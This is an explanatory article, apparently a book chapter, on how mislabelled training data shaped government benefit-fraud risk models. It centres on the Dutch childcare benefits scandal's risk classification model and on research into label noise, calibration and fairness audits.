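In April 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS and the website that claimants and employers use, according to its announcement, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The new system is now called MiUI. Technical problems delayed its launch from December 2025, according to NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026).

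According to the Michigan West Coast Chamber of Commerce's *Michigan Employers*, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took its old website offline for several days in February 2026 while it transferred data, and employers were due to start using MiUI for their unemployment taxes on 23 February. The agency scheduled the benefits functions for later in the year, according to its *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026).

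It is unclear what will happen to the old fraud findings when the agency moves its benefits records. If it copies only the latest status and balance, the new records won't show how each finding arose. Mendyk's file might then show an admission of fraud and a payment, but not that the computer decided her case within seconds or that the letters went to the wrong address. To assess such a label, a future analyst would need the original finding, the result of any review or appeal, the "batch" entries and the returned mail.

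## The Dutch benefits model trained on its own agency's corrections

The Dutch benefits agency built a model that learned from past cases, unlike Robodebt and MiDAS. From April 2013 to November 2019, the *risk classification model* selected housing and childcare benefit applications for staff to check by hand. The agency trained it on applications that staff had already judged to be correct or incorrect. Some of those judgments were wrong, for instance because papers had gone missing, so false labels could enter the training data, though nobody knows how many did.

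The model was part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years the benefits agency, Toeslagen, demanded large repayments from parents over small mistakes or missing papers, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of families got into serious difficulty, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A recovery organisation has been compensating parents since 2020. Toeslagen was part of the tax administration at the time and is now called Dienst Toeslagen. The model was only one way people came under investigation. Others included tips, group investigations and a separate selection of people who received large amounts.

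### How the model learned

The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) described the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). In 2013 employees drew up a list of *indicators*, their name for features, and collected examples of correct and incorrect applications. At first, most examples were applications that staff had already checked by hand.

Training weighted each indicator by how well it separated the correct examples from the incorrect ones. If errors were more common when a child's daycare was far from home, the model might add to the score of anyone who lived more than ten kilometres away. Values typical of correct applications lowered the score. The parents' own contribution to the childcare bill was often a strong indicator, because staff had found more errors where it was small. Parents on low incomes generally pay the smallest share,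 so this indicator would have tended to raise their scores.

Once a month, just before payments went out, the agency calculated a score between 0 and 1 for every draft decision. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. A check could take several months. During that time, new applicants received nothing, and existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

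The results of these checks became new examples for the model. Staff also assessed some applications picked at random. The weights changed as the examples changed, and the agency dropped indicators that no longer helped to predict errors.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, an assessment of the model's effects on privacy, lists the steps of this cycle as "time travel", training, testing and updating. "Time travel" probably meant restoring the data to how it looked when the person applied. Otherwise the model could have learned from changes caused by the check itself, a problem that Helwegen and colleagues also had to avoid in their welfare experiment.

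The agency stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It permanently withdrew the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

### How missing papers produced "incorrect" examples

When an employee saw something wrong in a selected application, they asked the applicant for documents. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the agency wrongly corrected benefits when applicants did not send the documents or when the agency failed to record them properly. The ministry also mentions lost evidence. Its letter does not describe any step that kept such cases out of the training examples.

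*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study by Dienst Toeslagen, shows how often people did not reply. The agency examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks, and two professors supervised the work. Half of each group concerned childcare benefit. The model-selected childcare files included 100 for each of five outcomes and another 100 from people whom the recovery organisation had recognised as victims of the scandal.

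| Childcare files selected by the model (100 per row) | Applicant sent a request | No full reply | Reminder sent after no full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 92 | 88 | 6 |
| Reduced by 45 percent or more | 83 | 30 | 18 |
| Reduced by less than 45 percent | 74 | 27 | 19 |
| Unchanged | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| Increased | 74 | 14 | 9 |
| Recognised victims | 82 | 57 | 15 |
| Total | 448 | 221 | 71 |

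Of the 448 applicants who received a request, 221 did not reply fully, and the agency reminded 71 of these. The study deliberately took equal numbers from each outcome, so these totals cannot be used to estimate rates among all the applications that the model selected, but the outcomes can be compared with each other. Where the agency stopped the benefit, almost nobody had replied fully, and reminders were rare. The same was true in the housing files, where 82 of the 93 people who received a request before losing their benefit had not replied fully, and the agency reminded nine of them.

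The law required the agency to send a request, then a reminder, and to stop the benefit only after the deadline in the reminder had passed. In some procedures, the agency reminded the person to reply and stopped the benefit in the same letter. The figures suggest that it often sent no reminder. Stopping a benefit in these ways might lack a lawful basis even if the person was not entitled to it, although Dienst Toeslagen did not assess whether individual decisions were lawful.

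These 88 childcare labels may be correct, since some of the applicants may have had no childcare costs and so nothing to send. The letters were almost always clear about which documents the agency needed, so confusing requests are unlikely to explain most of the missing replies. But like Anna's caseworker, the agency knew only that it had not received the papers. It often had more evidence when it reduced a benefit, because 71 of the people whose benefit it reduced had replied fully and 57 had not.

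The agency did not always correct a decision when missing documents arrived late. *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), a draft report by the consulting firm PwC on people whom the agency suspected of fraud, describes one case. In November 2016 the agency stopped a parent's childcare benefit for lack of evidence and backdated the decision to February. By early January an employee had received and approved all the documents. The employee noted that the parent was entitled to the benefit, but left the earlier decision in place because it was up to the parent to prove the case. The parent eventually received the money. The agency's fraud team handled this case, so it may never have been a training example for the model, but the file, like Anna's, contained a wrong decision and, elsewhere, the right answer.

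### All-or-nothing enforcement

Until the end of 2019, the agency applied the benefit rules very strictly. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full contribution could lose the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose Eva, an invented parent, has childcare costs of €12,000. The benefit covers 90 percent, or €10,800, and she has to pay the remaining €1,200 herself, but she can prove she paid only €1,000 of it. If the agency reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she can prove, she would receive 90 percent of €11,800, which is €10,620, and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she has to repay the full €10,800.

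Either way, the model would receive the same label, "incorrect". The label may be accurate, because Eva did not fully meet the requirement. The injustice lies in how much the agency demanded. An unfair decision can still produce an accurate label, so removing every case the agency treated too harshly would also remove some genuine errors.

Later recognition as a victim is also a poor test of whether a particular label was false, because people could qualify through something that happened in another year or another check. In the childcare sample, the recovery organisation had recognised 35 of the 100 people whose benefit the agency stopped after the model selected them, and 32 of the 100 whose benefit it increased.

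Strict enforcement also affected the agency's records of intent. According to Dienst Toeslagen, in some periods any debt above a certain amount automatically led to a finding of "intent or gross negligence", known as O/GS. The agency could refuse people with this label a payment plan that took account of their income. It applied the label to 12 percent of the childcare applications that the model had selected and to 0.9 percent of the housing applications. The agency suggests that the automatic rule may explain the difference, since childcare debts were often larger. In Eva's case, €200 in missing receipts could have led to a debt of €10,800 and then to an O/GS finding.

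The agency could also treat silence as evidence of intent. PwC describes a person who had not answered the agency's requests about childcare benefit for 2009, 2010 and 2011. The agency set the benefit to zero for all three years, which left the person with a debt of more than €100,000. When the person asked for debt relief in 2016, an employee noted that they had never objected to the decisions and concluded that intent was "not unthinkable", and the agency refused the request.

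The model's labels recorded errors, not intent, so it probably was not trained on these findings. But a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the agency, when using the model, had confused the risk of an incorrect application with the risk of a fraudulent one.

### Who the model selected

The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an analysis that the finance ministry sent to parliament in 2022, compares the people selected with everyone who received the same benefit.

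| Characteristic | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Housing: selected | Housing: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% | 69% | 93% |
| Average yearly income* | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% | not given | not given |
| Median time since citizen number was activated | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |
| Average number of outstanding repayment demands | not given | not given | 2.9 | 0.8 |

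*Applicant's income for childcare benefit and household income for housing benefit.

Some of the indicators were plausible signs of a mistake. One was a rent divisible by ten, which appeared in 42 percent of the selected housing applications but only 6 percent of all housing applications. The ministry supposes that the designers took a round figure as a sign that the applicant had not copied the rent from the contract. Other indicators described the applicant's circumstances. LINDA. reported that the agency had confirmed to two news organisations that it had used low income as an indicator since at least March 2016, and that a higher income reduced the score.

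The ministry attributes part of the pattern to the benefit system itself. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits, so they can also end up with the largest debts. This is a good reason to help them apply correctly, but it does not show that they made more errors. As with the claimants who had moved house, the recorded errors may partly reflect who found it harder to supply documents, such as people with unstable incomes or little Dutch.

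Past errors could also enter the housing model as inputs, like Anna's cancelled debt. One indicator was the number of outstanding repayment demands a person had, and the ministry notes that such debts could come from earlier corrections. The model's documentation also describes a list of people whose benefit the agency had set to zero after an earlier check, although not everything documented was put into use.

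### The nationality indicator

The model had an indicator for whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the agency included the indicator partly because of a fraud in which a group of Bulgarians had claimed benefits using false addresses. Its staff had also found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013 and, after hearing the agency's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

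In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the agency had less intrusive options. The authority fined the tax administration in December 2021. The finding is about using nationality to select people, so it would stand even if every label were correct.

The indicator became less important over time. According to the ministry, this happened because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The ministry thinks better help, including information in other languages, may have contributed. The agency removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. If the ministry's explanation is right, learning from further checks weakened a mistaken assumption that staff had built into the model at the start.

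The mix of people selected changed less than this suggests. In November 2019, after removing the indicator, the agency looked at the people with the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. People without Dutch nationality made up 21 percent of this group and 4.5 percent of everyone else.

An indicator's weight reflects only what it adds to the others. If income, living alone and other characteristics already identified many of the same people, nationality would have added little. The model also used the age of a person's citizen number, which, according to the documentation, was meant to show how long the person had been in the Netherlands. The agency now acknowledges that this indicator had a discriminatory effect too.

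It is difficult to calculate how much any one indicator mattered, because the weights changed repeatedly and indicators could strengthen or weaken each other. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* points out that the selected people differed from the rest in many ways, so most would probably have remained in the highest group even if one characteristic had been different. Nationality alone therefore probably does not explain most selections, but this does not rule out discrimination through a combination of characteristics.

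### How far false labels affected the model

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the selected applications. This rate may overstate how well the model found errors because, like a held-out test on an agency's own labels, it counts a wrongly stopped benefit as a success. The rate would also be more useful alongside the correction rate for randomly chosen applications, which the ministry's letter does not give. Applicants objected in about 3,700 cases, some of them successfully, but people who never opened their letters were unlikely to object.

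There is reason to doubt that staff simply confirmed the model's predictions. The people who checked the applications did not know the score or why the agency had selected a case. They assessed each case against the legal requirements, and in a substantial minority they left the benefit unchanged or increased it. These results gave the model examples of high scores that turned out to be unjustified.

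The scores were not completely kept from staff. A team that screened reports of abuse added the model's scores to its assessments and could pass this information to the employees who did manual checks. The agency also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities, and to decide whether to investigate people linked to suspected terrorist financing. It was still using scores from late 2019 for these purposes in July 2020, months after the last run of the model. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined this wider use. According to Dienst Toeslagen, PwC found that using the scores in these partnerships had not led directly to reduced or stopped benefits.

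Dienst Toeslagen also found no evidence that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than those selected in other ways. Staff telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the 1,200 model files and 83 of the 1,200 others. In the model's childcare files, they sent reminders after an incomplete reply 71 times out of 221, compared with 14 out of 197 in the other checks. The housing comparison is less useful because most people in that group had recently been through another check and the agency rarely asked them for anything.

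This is evidence against the model having caused unusually harsh treatment, but it gives little reason to trust the labels. The two professors warned that the agency may have been unnecessarily hard on applicants in every group. If all its checks treated missing papers the same way, they could all produce the same kind of false label. Adding examples from other checks or from random applications would not have solved this unless staff handled those cases more carefully.

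The model did worse on one measure, the share of people staff marked for "deviating treatment" after a check. This mark sent every later application or change to an employee. Staff applied it in 39 percent of the childcare files from the model and 31 percent of the comparison files. Among people whose childcare benefit the agency had stopped, the figures were 91 and 51 percent. A person who had missed one letter was therefore likely to face further manual handling, although staff rarely asked for new evidence the next time.

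No inquiry has reassessed the individual cases. The researchers who examined the files recorded which steps staff had taken but deliberately gave no opinion on whether the decisions were right. They argued that a new assessment could reach a different conclusion because the law and the available information might have changed. Some of the older data is missing. For example, the agency can no longer retrieve the indicator values of the applications it selected in 2014.

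The agency made wrongful corrections, and it trained the model on the results of manual checks. Some of those corrections were very likely among the training examples, but the share of false labels and their effect on the scores are unknown. When the agency began work on a successor model in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples.

### The fraud register and the monitoring list

The agency kept other records of people it considered risky, and these are easy to confuse with the model's training data.

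| System | What it was | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | A monthly score for housing and childcare benefit applications | A manual check of the highest scores |
| FSV | A register of fraud suspicions that also contained ordinary questions and requests | An investigation, or suspicion from other staff who looked the person up |
| Monitoring list | A list of people under closer supervision | A manual check of every new application or change |
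| "1x1" mark | A tick beside a person's entry in FSV and the debt collection system | Refusal of a payment plan or debt relief |

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) states that the agency used data from the monitoring list to train and test risk models until 2019. This seems to conflict with PwC's draft report, which states that, as far as was then known, FSV was not an input for the "risk selection model". PwC adds that the model's results did not cause people to be registered in FSV. The "risk selection model" appears to be the risk classification model.

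The two statements concern different records, so both could be true. But the evidence for the claim about the monitoring list is weak. Enbergs and colleagues give no source for it. Two sentences later, they cite the final version of PwC's report, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen*, for the average time people spent on the list. PwC discusses the list at length in its draft without describing it as training data, and the finance ministry does not name it as a source of examples in its letter.

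The sources also describe the list differently. Enbergs and colleagues write that one of several risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list. According to PwC, the benefits system automatically held every application or change from someone on the list until an employee approved it, which would not have required a score.

The list could still have influenced the model indirectly. It led to manual checks, and the agency used the results of manual checks as training examples. FSV could have had a similar effect, because staff often added people to the register and the list on the same day. If an investigation then led to a debt, that debt could raise the person's score for housing benefit. No source confirms that the training examples included checks from the list, so it is safer to treat the training claim as unproven.

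Either record would have been a poor source of fraud labels. PwC studied 450 people's files to estimate what had happened to the 9,084 benefit recipients whom the agency added to FSV between 2014 and 2019. In 64 percent of cases, the agency concluded that the person had received benefit unlawfully, which meant only that they were not entitled to some or all of it. It found the benefit lawful in 13 percent of cases, and PwC could find no conclusion for the remaining 23 percent. About 2,000 people appeared in the register as fraudsters although the agency had found them not at fault or had never investigated whether they were.

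Even a fraud victim could be registered in FSV. One person reported that someone else had used their login to claim benefits and had received the money. The agency demanded repayment from the person who reported this, and registered them when they phoned to ask why.

People stayed on the monitoring list for about five years on average. Those the agency found to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence stayed no longer than those whose investigations had cleared them or had no known result. An analyst who used the list as a label therefore could not have told these groups apart.

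### The "1x1" mark

A "1x1" mark in FSV assigned a case to a team at the national debt collection centre that paid extra attention to possible fraud. Some debt collectors took the mark to mean that fraud had been proved, though it did not. When people asked for a payment plan based on their income, or for help with their debts, the centre was supposed to ask the benefits agency whether they had acted in good faith. Under work pressure, its staff sometimes checked FSV for the mark instead and refused the request if they found it.

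PwC estimates that about 2,500 of the 9,084 people had the mark. Around 100 kept it after an investigation found that their benefits were lawful. In about 1,000 cases, the authorities refused someone with the mark a payment plan or debt relief without having concluded that the person was to blame for the debt. PwC could not rule out that the mark contributed to these refusals.

The collection centre sent the benefits agency lists of people who had a "1x1" mark in the debt collection system but were not yet in FSV, and asked it to register them there with the same mark. The agency registered them in groups and also ticked the box for fraud. An employee who later checked both systems would have found two matching entries, although one was only a copy of the other.

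## What a model learns when labels are wrong

Nobody knows how many of the Dutch model's training labels were false, but researchers can calculate how a given share of false labels would change a model's scores. The effect depends heavily on who receives the false labels. The term *label noise* covers any difference between a recorded label and the truth, whether random or systematic.

### Two error rates

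Suppose an agency records a fraction *a* of real violations as clean and a fraction *b* of innocent cases as violations.

Take a large number of claimants with the same features, and let *p* be the share who have really committed a violation. The agency correctly records (1 − a) × p of the claimants as violators and wrongly adds b × (1 − p). Together these give

recorded rate = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b) × p

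A flexible model with enough data will learn the recorded rate, because its training data contains no other.

If *a* and *b* are the same for everyone, the labeling errors change the scores but not their order. Suppose *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 1 percent. People with a true risk of 2 percent then receive a score of 2.6 percent, and people with a true risk of 10 percent receive 8.9 percent. The difference between any two people's scores is 79 percent of the difference between their true risks, so the person with the higher risk still has the higher score. An agency that checks its 1,000 highest-scoring claims would therefore choose the same claims as it would with perfect labels. But an agency that acts only on scores above 50 percent would miss someone with a true risk of 60 percent, who now scores 48 percent.

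The order holds only while a + b is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the last part of the formula disappears and everyone gets the same score. When it is above 1, innocent people are more likely than violators to have a recorded violation, so the order reverses.

Where violations are rare, mislabeling innocent people (at rate b) usually does more damage than mislabeling violators (at rate a). Among 10,000 people with 200 real violations, raising a by one percentage point hides two violations, while raising b by one point creates 98 false ones. For the same reason, b can be small even when most findings are false. The reversal rate of about 70 percent for MiDAS is a share of the fraud findings, so an analyst could not use it as b. Calculating b would also require knowing how many innocent claimants the agency had not accused.

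### When errors fall mainly on one group

Claimants who have recently moved often miss the agency's letters. Suppose movers and settled claimants both have a true violation rate of 2 percent, and the agency misses 20 percent of violations in each group. Suppose also that it wrongly records a violation for 1 percent of innocent settled claimants and 5 percent of innocent movers.

| | Settled claimants | Recent movers |
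|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real violations | 200 | 200 |
| Real violations on record | 160 | 160 |
| False violations on record | 98 | 490 |
| Score the model learns | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Share of recorded violations that are real | 62% | 25% |

The model scores movers two and a half times as high as settled claimants, although the groups are equally honest. A settled claimant would need a true risk of about 7 percent to reach the movers' score of 6.5 percent. A mover with no risk would still score 5 percent, the same as a settled claimant with a true risk of about 5 percent. Because a + b is far below 1 in both groups, the model ranks claimants correctly within each group, but not between groups.

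Group-dependent errors like these are a form of instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the features of the case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes this from symmetric noise, which flips every label with the same probability, and from class-conditional noise, which depends only on the true label. It notes that label noise in practice is often instance-dependent.

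Checking again may not correct such errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) describes an experiment that corrupted the same labels ten times. Class-dependent errors fell on different cases each time, while instance-dependent errors repeatedly fell on the same ones. The error in Anna's claim resembles the instance-dependent kind, because if the agency repeated its payroll comparison and again wrote to her old flat, it would probably reach the same false finding.

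Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula also works when each case has its own error rates, and they identified conditions under which a model can still learn the right order. Broadly, the errors must be most common in borderline cases and must follow the true risk in a regular way. Those conditions might hold when two careful caseworkers disagree about a difficult claim, but they don't hold for errors caused by missing letters, because a person's address history can affect the label without affecting their honesty.

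Menon and colleagues also proved that if a label is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and that chance is always below half, the best yes-or-no prediction stays the same. This is little help to a fraud team, because the result applies to a cut-off of 50 percent and very few claimants are more likely than not to have committed fraud. To flag the same people as it would with correct labels, an agency with a cut-off of 10 percent would have to raise it to 10.8 percent for people whose labels are wrong 1 percent of the time, and to 14 percent for people whose labels are wrong 5 percent of the time. It would need to know those error rates first.

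### An experiment with false labels in one group

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested group-dependent errors on standard research datasets. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for instance from "good credit risk" to "bad credit risk". This is like raising b for one group of claimants. They kept the test data unchanged so they could compare the predictions with the original labels.

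The models did not receive gender, ethnicity or the other group characteristics as features. The researchers measured how well the remaining features predicted a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results for tabular data. For each group, they also took the people whose original label was favourable and calculated the share for whom the model also predicted a favourable label. The "gap" is the difference in this share between the groups.

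| What the model predicted, and the groups compared | How well other features revealed the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 points | 43 points | 63 points |
| Low violent crime rate, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| High income, by gender | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
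| Good credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| No reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

False labels did the most harm where other features revealed the group. When 20 percent of labels were changed, the increase was statistically significant in the two income tests but not in the other four. The results suggest that deleting a sensitive characteristic gives little protection when the rest of the record can reveal it. The Dutch agency had a similar experience after it removed the nationality indicator.

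False labels can do harm even where the gaps are small, as at the bottom of the table. In the employment test, the model also recognised fewer people in the advantaged group, whose labels nobody had changed. It could not easily separate the groups, so the false labels lowered its predictions for both.

The researchers also compared false labels with missing data. In the income test by gender, removing every woman from the training data widened the gap to 21 points, the same gap that resulted from changing 20 percent of the women's favourable labels. In most other tests, removing the disadvantaged group had little effect. In six of eight tests, two of which used medical images, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it with 20 percent of its labels false. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak grounds for excluding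 any group. The results do show that adding records from a badly labelled group may not improve an agency's model.

The artificial errors in this experiment were larger than the 5 percent in the movers example, and the researchers had to treat the original labels as correct. But research on medical images suggests a similar pattern. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier findings that image models tolerate general label noise but are sensitive to systematic errors, even modest ones.

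An agency might try to solve the problem by requiring the model to treat the groups equally. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh examined models trained on the decisions of someone who wrongly rejected some qualified members of one group. Without a fairness rule, such a model sets a higher bar for that group and leaves the other group's bar unchanged.

The effect of a fairness rule depends on what it equalises. The researchers proved that a rule requiring equal acceptance rates, either overall or among qualified people, still achieves them despite the false labels. But the errors can make acceptance harder for everyone, including the group whose labels were right. A rule that equalises acceptance among unqualified people does not achieve its goal, because the false labels put some qualified people in that category.

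### When a faulty rule produced the labels

Random errors leave a model with correct examples that contradict the false ones. If one claimant with late wages has a false label and a hundred similar claimants have correct ones, the model will mostly learn from the hundred. A faulty rule mislabels all such claimants in the same way, so there are no correct labels to outweigh the false ones.

The formula also covers Robodebt's income averaging, which assigned the same debt to Ben, who owed nothing, and Carla, who had hidden her earnings. Among people with their combination of tax income and reported earnings, the department would record every real debt, so a is 0, and a debt for everyone who owed nothing, so b is 1. Since a + b equals 1, the model learns a score of 100 percent whatever the true rate is.

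This can happen to a small part of the population while the average error rates look acceptable. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore assumes that a + b is below 1 for every combination of features, since otherwise some labels would carry no information about the truth. That condition could fail for people with irregular work even if the agency labelled everyone else perfectly.

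*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) shows how readily a model can relearn a rule. Doctors describe liver failure with a score from 0 to 4 that depends only on the level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood. Using records from 620 intensive care patients, the researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from 45 clinical measurements, including bilirubin. They trained it on 323,404 measurement points and tested it on 80,671 others, where it gave the right score 98.1 percent of the time.

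To find out what the network had learned, simpler models were fitted to its predictions. A model using only bilirubin reproduced the predictions almost perfectly, and adding the other measurements did not improve the match. The network had learned the scoring table, which the doctors already had.

A second experiment showed what can happen when the rule's inputs are missing. The task was to find earlier patents relevant to a new application, and the labels came from a rule about which patents cited each other. In testing, a network that received the citations as features scored 100 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers set the citation features to zero in the test data, its score fell to 0. A network trained without citations scored 75.9 percent because it had learned to use the similarity between the documents instead.

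Neither of these rules was faulty, but a network would relearn a faulty rule just as easily, and its test result would look just as good. Removing the rule's inputs from the features would not necessarily prevent this. In the liver experiment, a simpler model without bilirubin could still account for 70 percent of the variation in the network's predictions using four other measurements. Similarly, a model without Ben's yearly income might partly reconstruct the averaging rule from his occupation and employment dates.

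### Why a good test result can mislead

A held-out test normally uses the agency's own labels, so it can count copied mistakes as successes. Suppose a rule caused the 490 false labels among the 10,000 movers, and a model learned to reproduce the agency's labels exactly. The model would flag all 650 people with a recorded violation and get a perfect test result, although 490 of them were innocent.

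A perfect fraud detector would flag only the 200 people who had committed violations. The agency had missed 40 of them, so the test would count those 40 as false alarms. It would also count the 490 innocent people as violations the detector had missed. An analyst who relied on this test would reject the perfect detector and choose the model that had copied the agency's mistakes.

A calibration check would not expose the problem either. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, violations turn up in 6.5 percent of the cases it scores at 6.5 percent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation that added increasing bias to one group's labels. The model remained calibrated against the biased labels at every level of bias. The movers' scores would also pass, because 6.5 percent of movers do have a violation on record.

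Fairness audits can fail for the same reason. An auditor who compared scores with recorded violations would find that they matched in both groups, and might conclude that the model treated movers fairly. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied this problem in tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. They calculated how an audit's results would change if arrests missed more offences, or included more false ones, in one racial group than in another. In two criminal justice datasets, even small differences in these errors between groups cast doubt on the original conclusions.

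A test can reveal such errors only if its labels come from a more reliable source, such as the Grand Chamber decisions that Steging and Zbiegień used. Most agencies would have to create these labels by deciding some cases again.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available feature can make its predictions worse when the labels are systematically wrong. Analysts often do this because they assume training will ignore whatever does not help.

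Let X stand for the features already in the model, Z for a new feature and Y for the true outcome. Ŷ is the score from a model that uses both X and Z and was trained on the recorded labels. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between score and truth. Their result can be rearranged to show that adding Z changes this error by

E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first part is how much Z spreads out the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and it always adds to the error. The second part is how closely these new differences in score follow real differences in outcome. Z improves the model only if the second part is large enough to offset the first. If Z predicts the recorded label but is unrelated to the true outcome, the second part is zero and the model gets worse.

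The movers illustrate this. If the two groups are the same size and the model has no data on who has moved, it gives everyone a score of 4.5 percent. That is too high, but the average squared distance from the true rate of 2 percent is more than a third smaller than when the model uses that data. The improvement depends on the other features not revealing who has moved, as the experiment by Ceccon and colleagues suggests.

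Wrong labels can even lead a model to treat a feature as a sign of higher risk when it is a sign of lower risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on whether people commit crimes, the person living there has probably committed fewer, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model trained on arrests would still give that person the higher risk score, since police are more likely to arrest them again.

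The researchers explored this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests to predict future arrests, and another also used whether the arrest had taken place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew how many crimes these people later committed, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better if, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas offended less. The model with the extra feature did better if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data alone which assumption was right.

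Their second example used a more direct measure of the truth. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although the aim is to find those with the greatest need. White patients have better access to care, so they tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, using artificial data designed to resemble real patient records. One model used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used 128, all describing current health.

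The smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Its training labels were just as poor as the larger model's, but it had fewer ways to learn the difference between cost and need.

More information generally helps if the label errors are random and unrelated to anything else. An agency therefore has to understand how its labels went wrong before it can decide which features to drop. For MiDAS, email preference might be a good feature to drop, since it could affect whether a claimant saw the questionnaire but has no obvious connection with fraud.

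An earlier decision can also change how often labels are wrong. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues reanalysed the health programme and compared patients who were already enrolled with those who were not. They counted how often patients had high costs without high need, and how often patients had low costs despite high need.

| Patients | Low need, but costs suggest high need (b) | High need, but costs suggest low need (a) |
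|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

The researchers think that enrolled patients received closer attention, which raised their costs even when they were no sicker than other patients. The formula would turn a 10 percent chance of high need into a score of about 39 percent for a patient outside the programme and 66 percent for one inside it. Benefit claimants under special supervision could be in a similar position. If staff check every change these claimants report, they will record more of the claimants' mistakes and more of the agency's.

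### Facts reused as judgments

A label can also be accurate but wrong for its purpose. For example, a payroll comparison may correctly record that two income figures differ. If an analyst later uses that record as a label for fraud, the model learns to treat the discrepancy as fraud, even though the comparison did not test for fraud.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, measured how much this substitution matters. They invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each had three forbidden features. One in the dress code was "short shorts or short skirt", according to Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

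For each set of rules, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited online workers to label them. For each item, twenty people who had not seen the rule stated whether the forbidden features were present. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

Descriptions usually produced more violations than direct judgments, though in principle the two methods should have given the same answer. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Telling people what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the difference.

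The researchers suggest that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging that person. Saying that someone broke the rules could harm them, while calling a skirt short only describes it. In the meal experiment, the two methods gave significantly different results for 63 percent of the items that people had disagreed about most when describing them.

Models trained on the descriptions were also harsher. They matched direct human judgments less accurately and predicted more violations where people had seen none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training and validation data.

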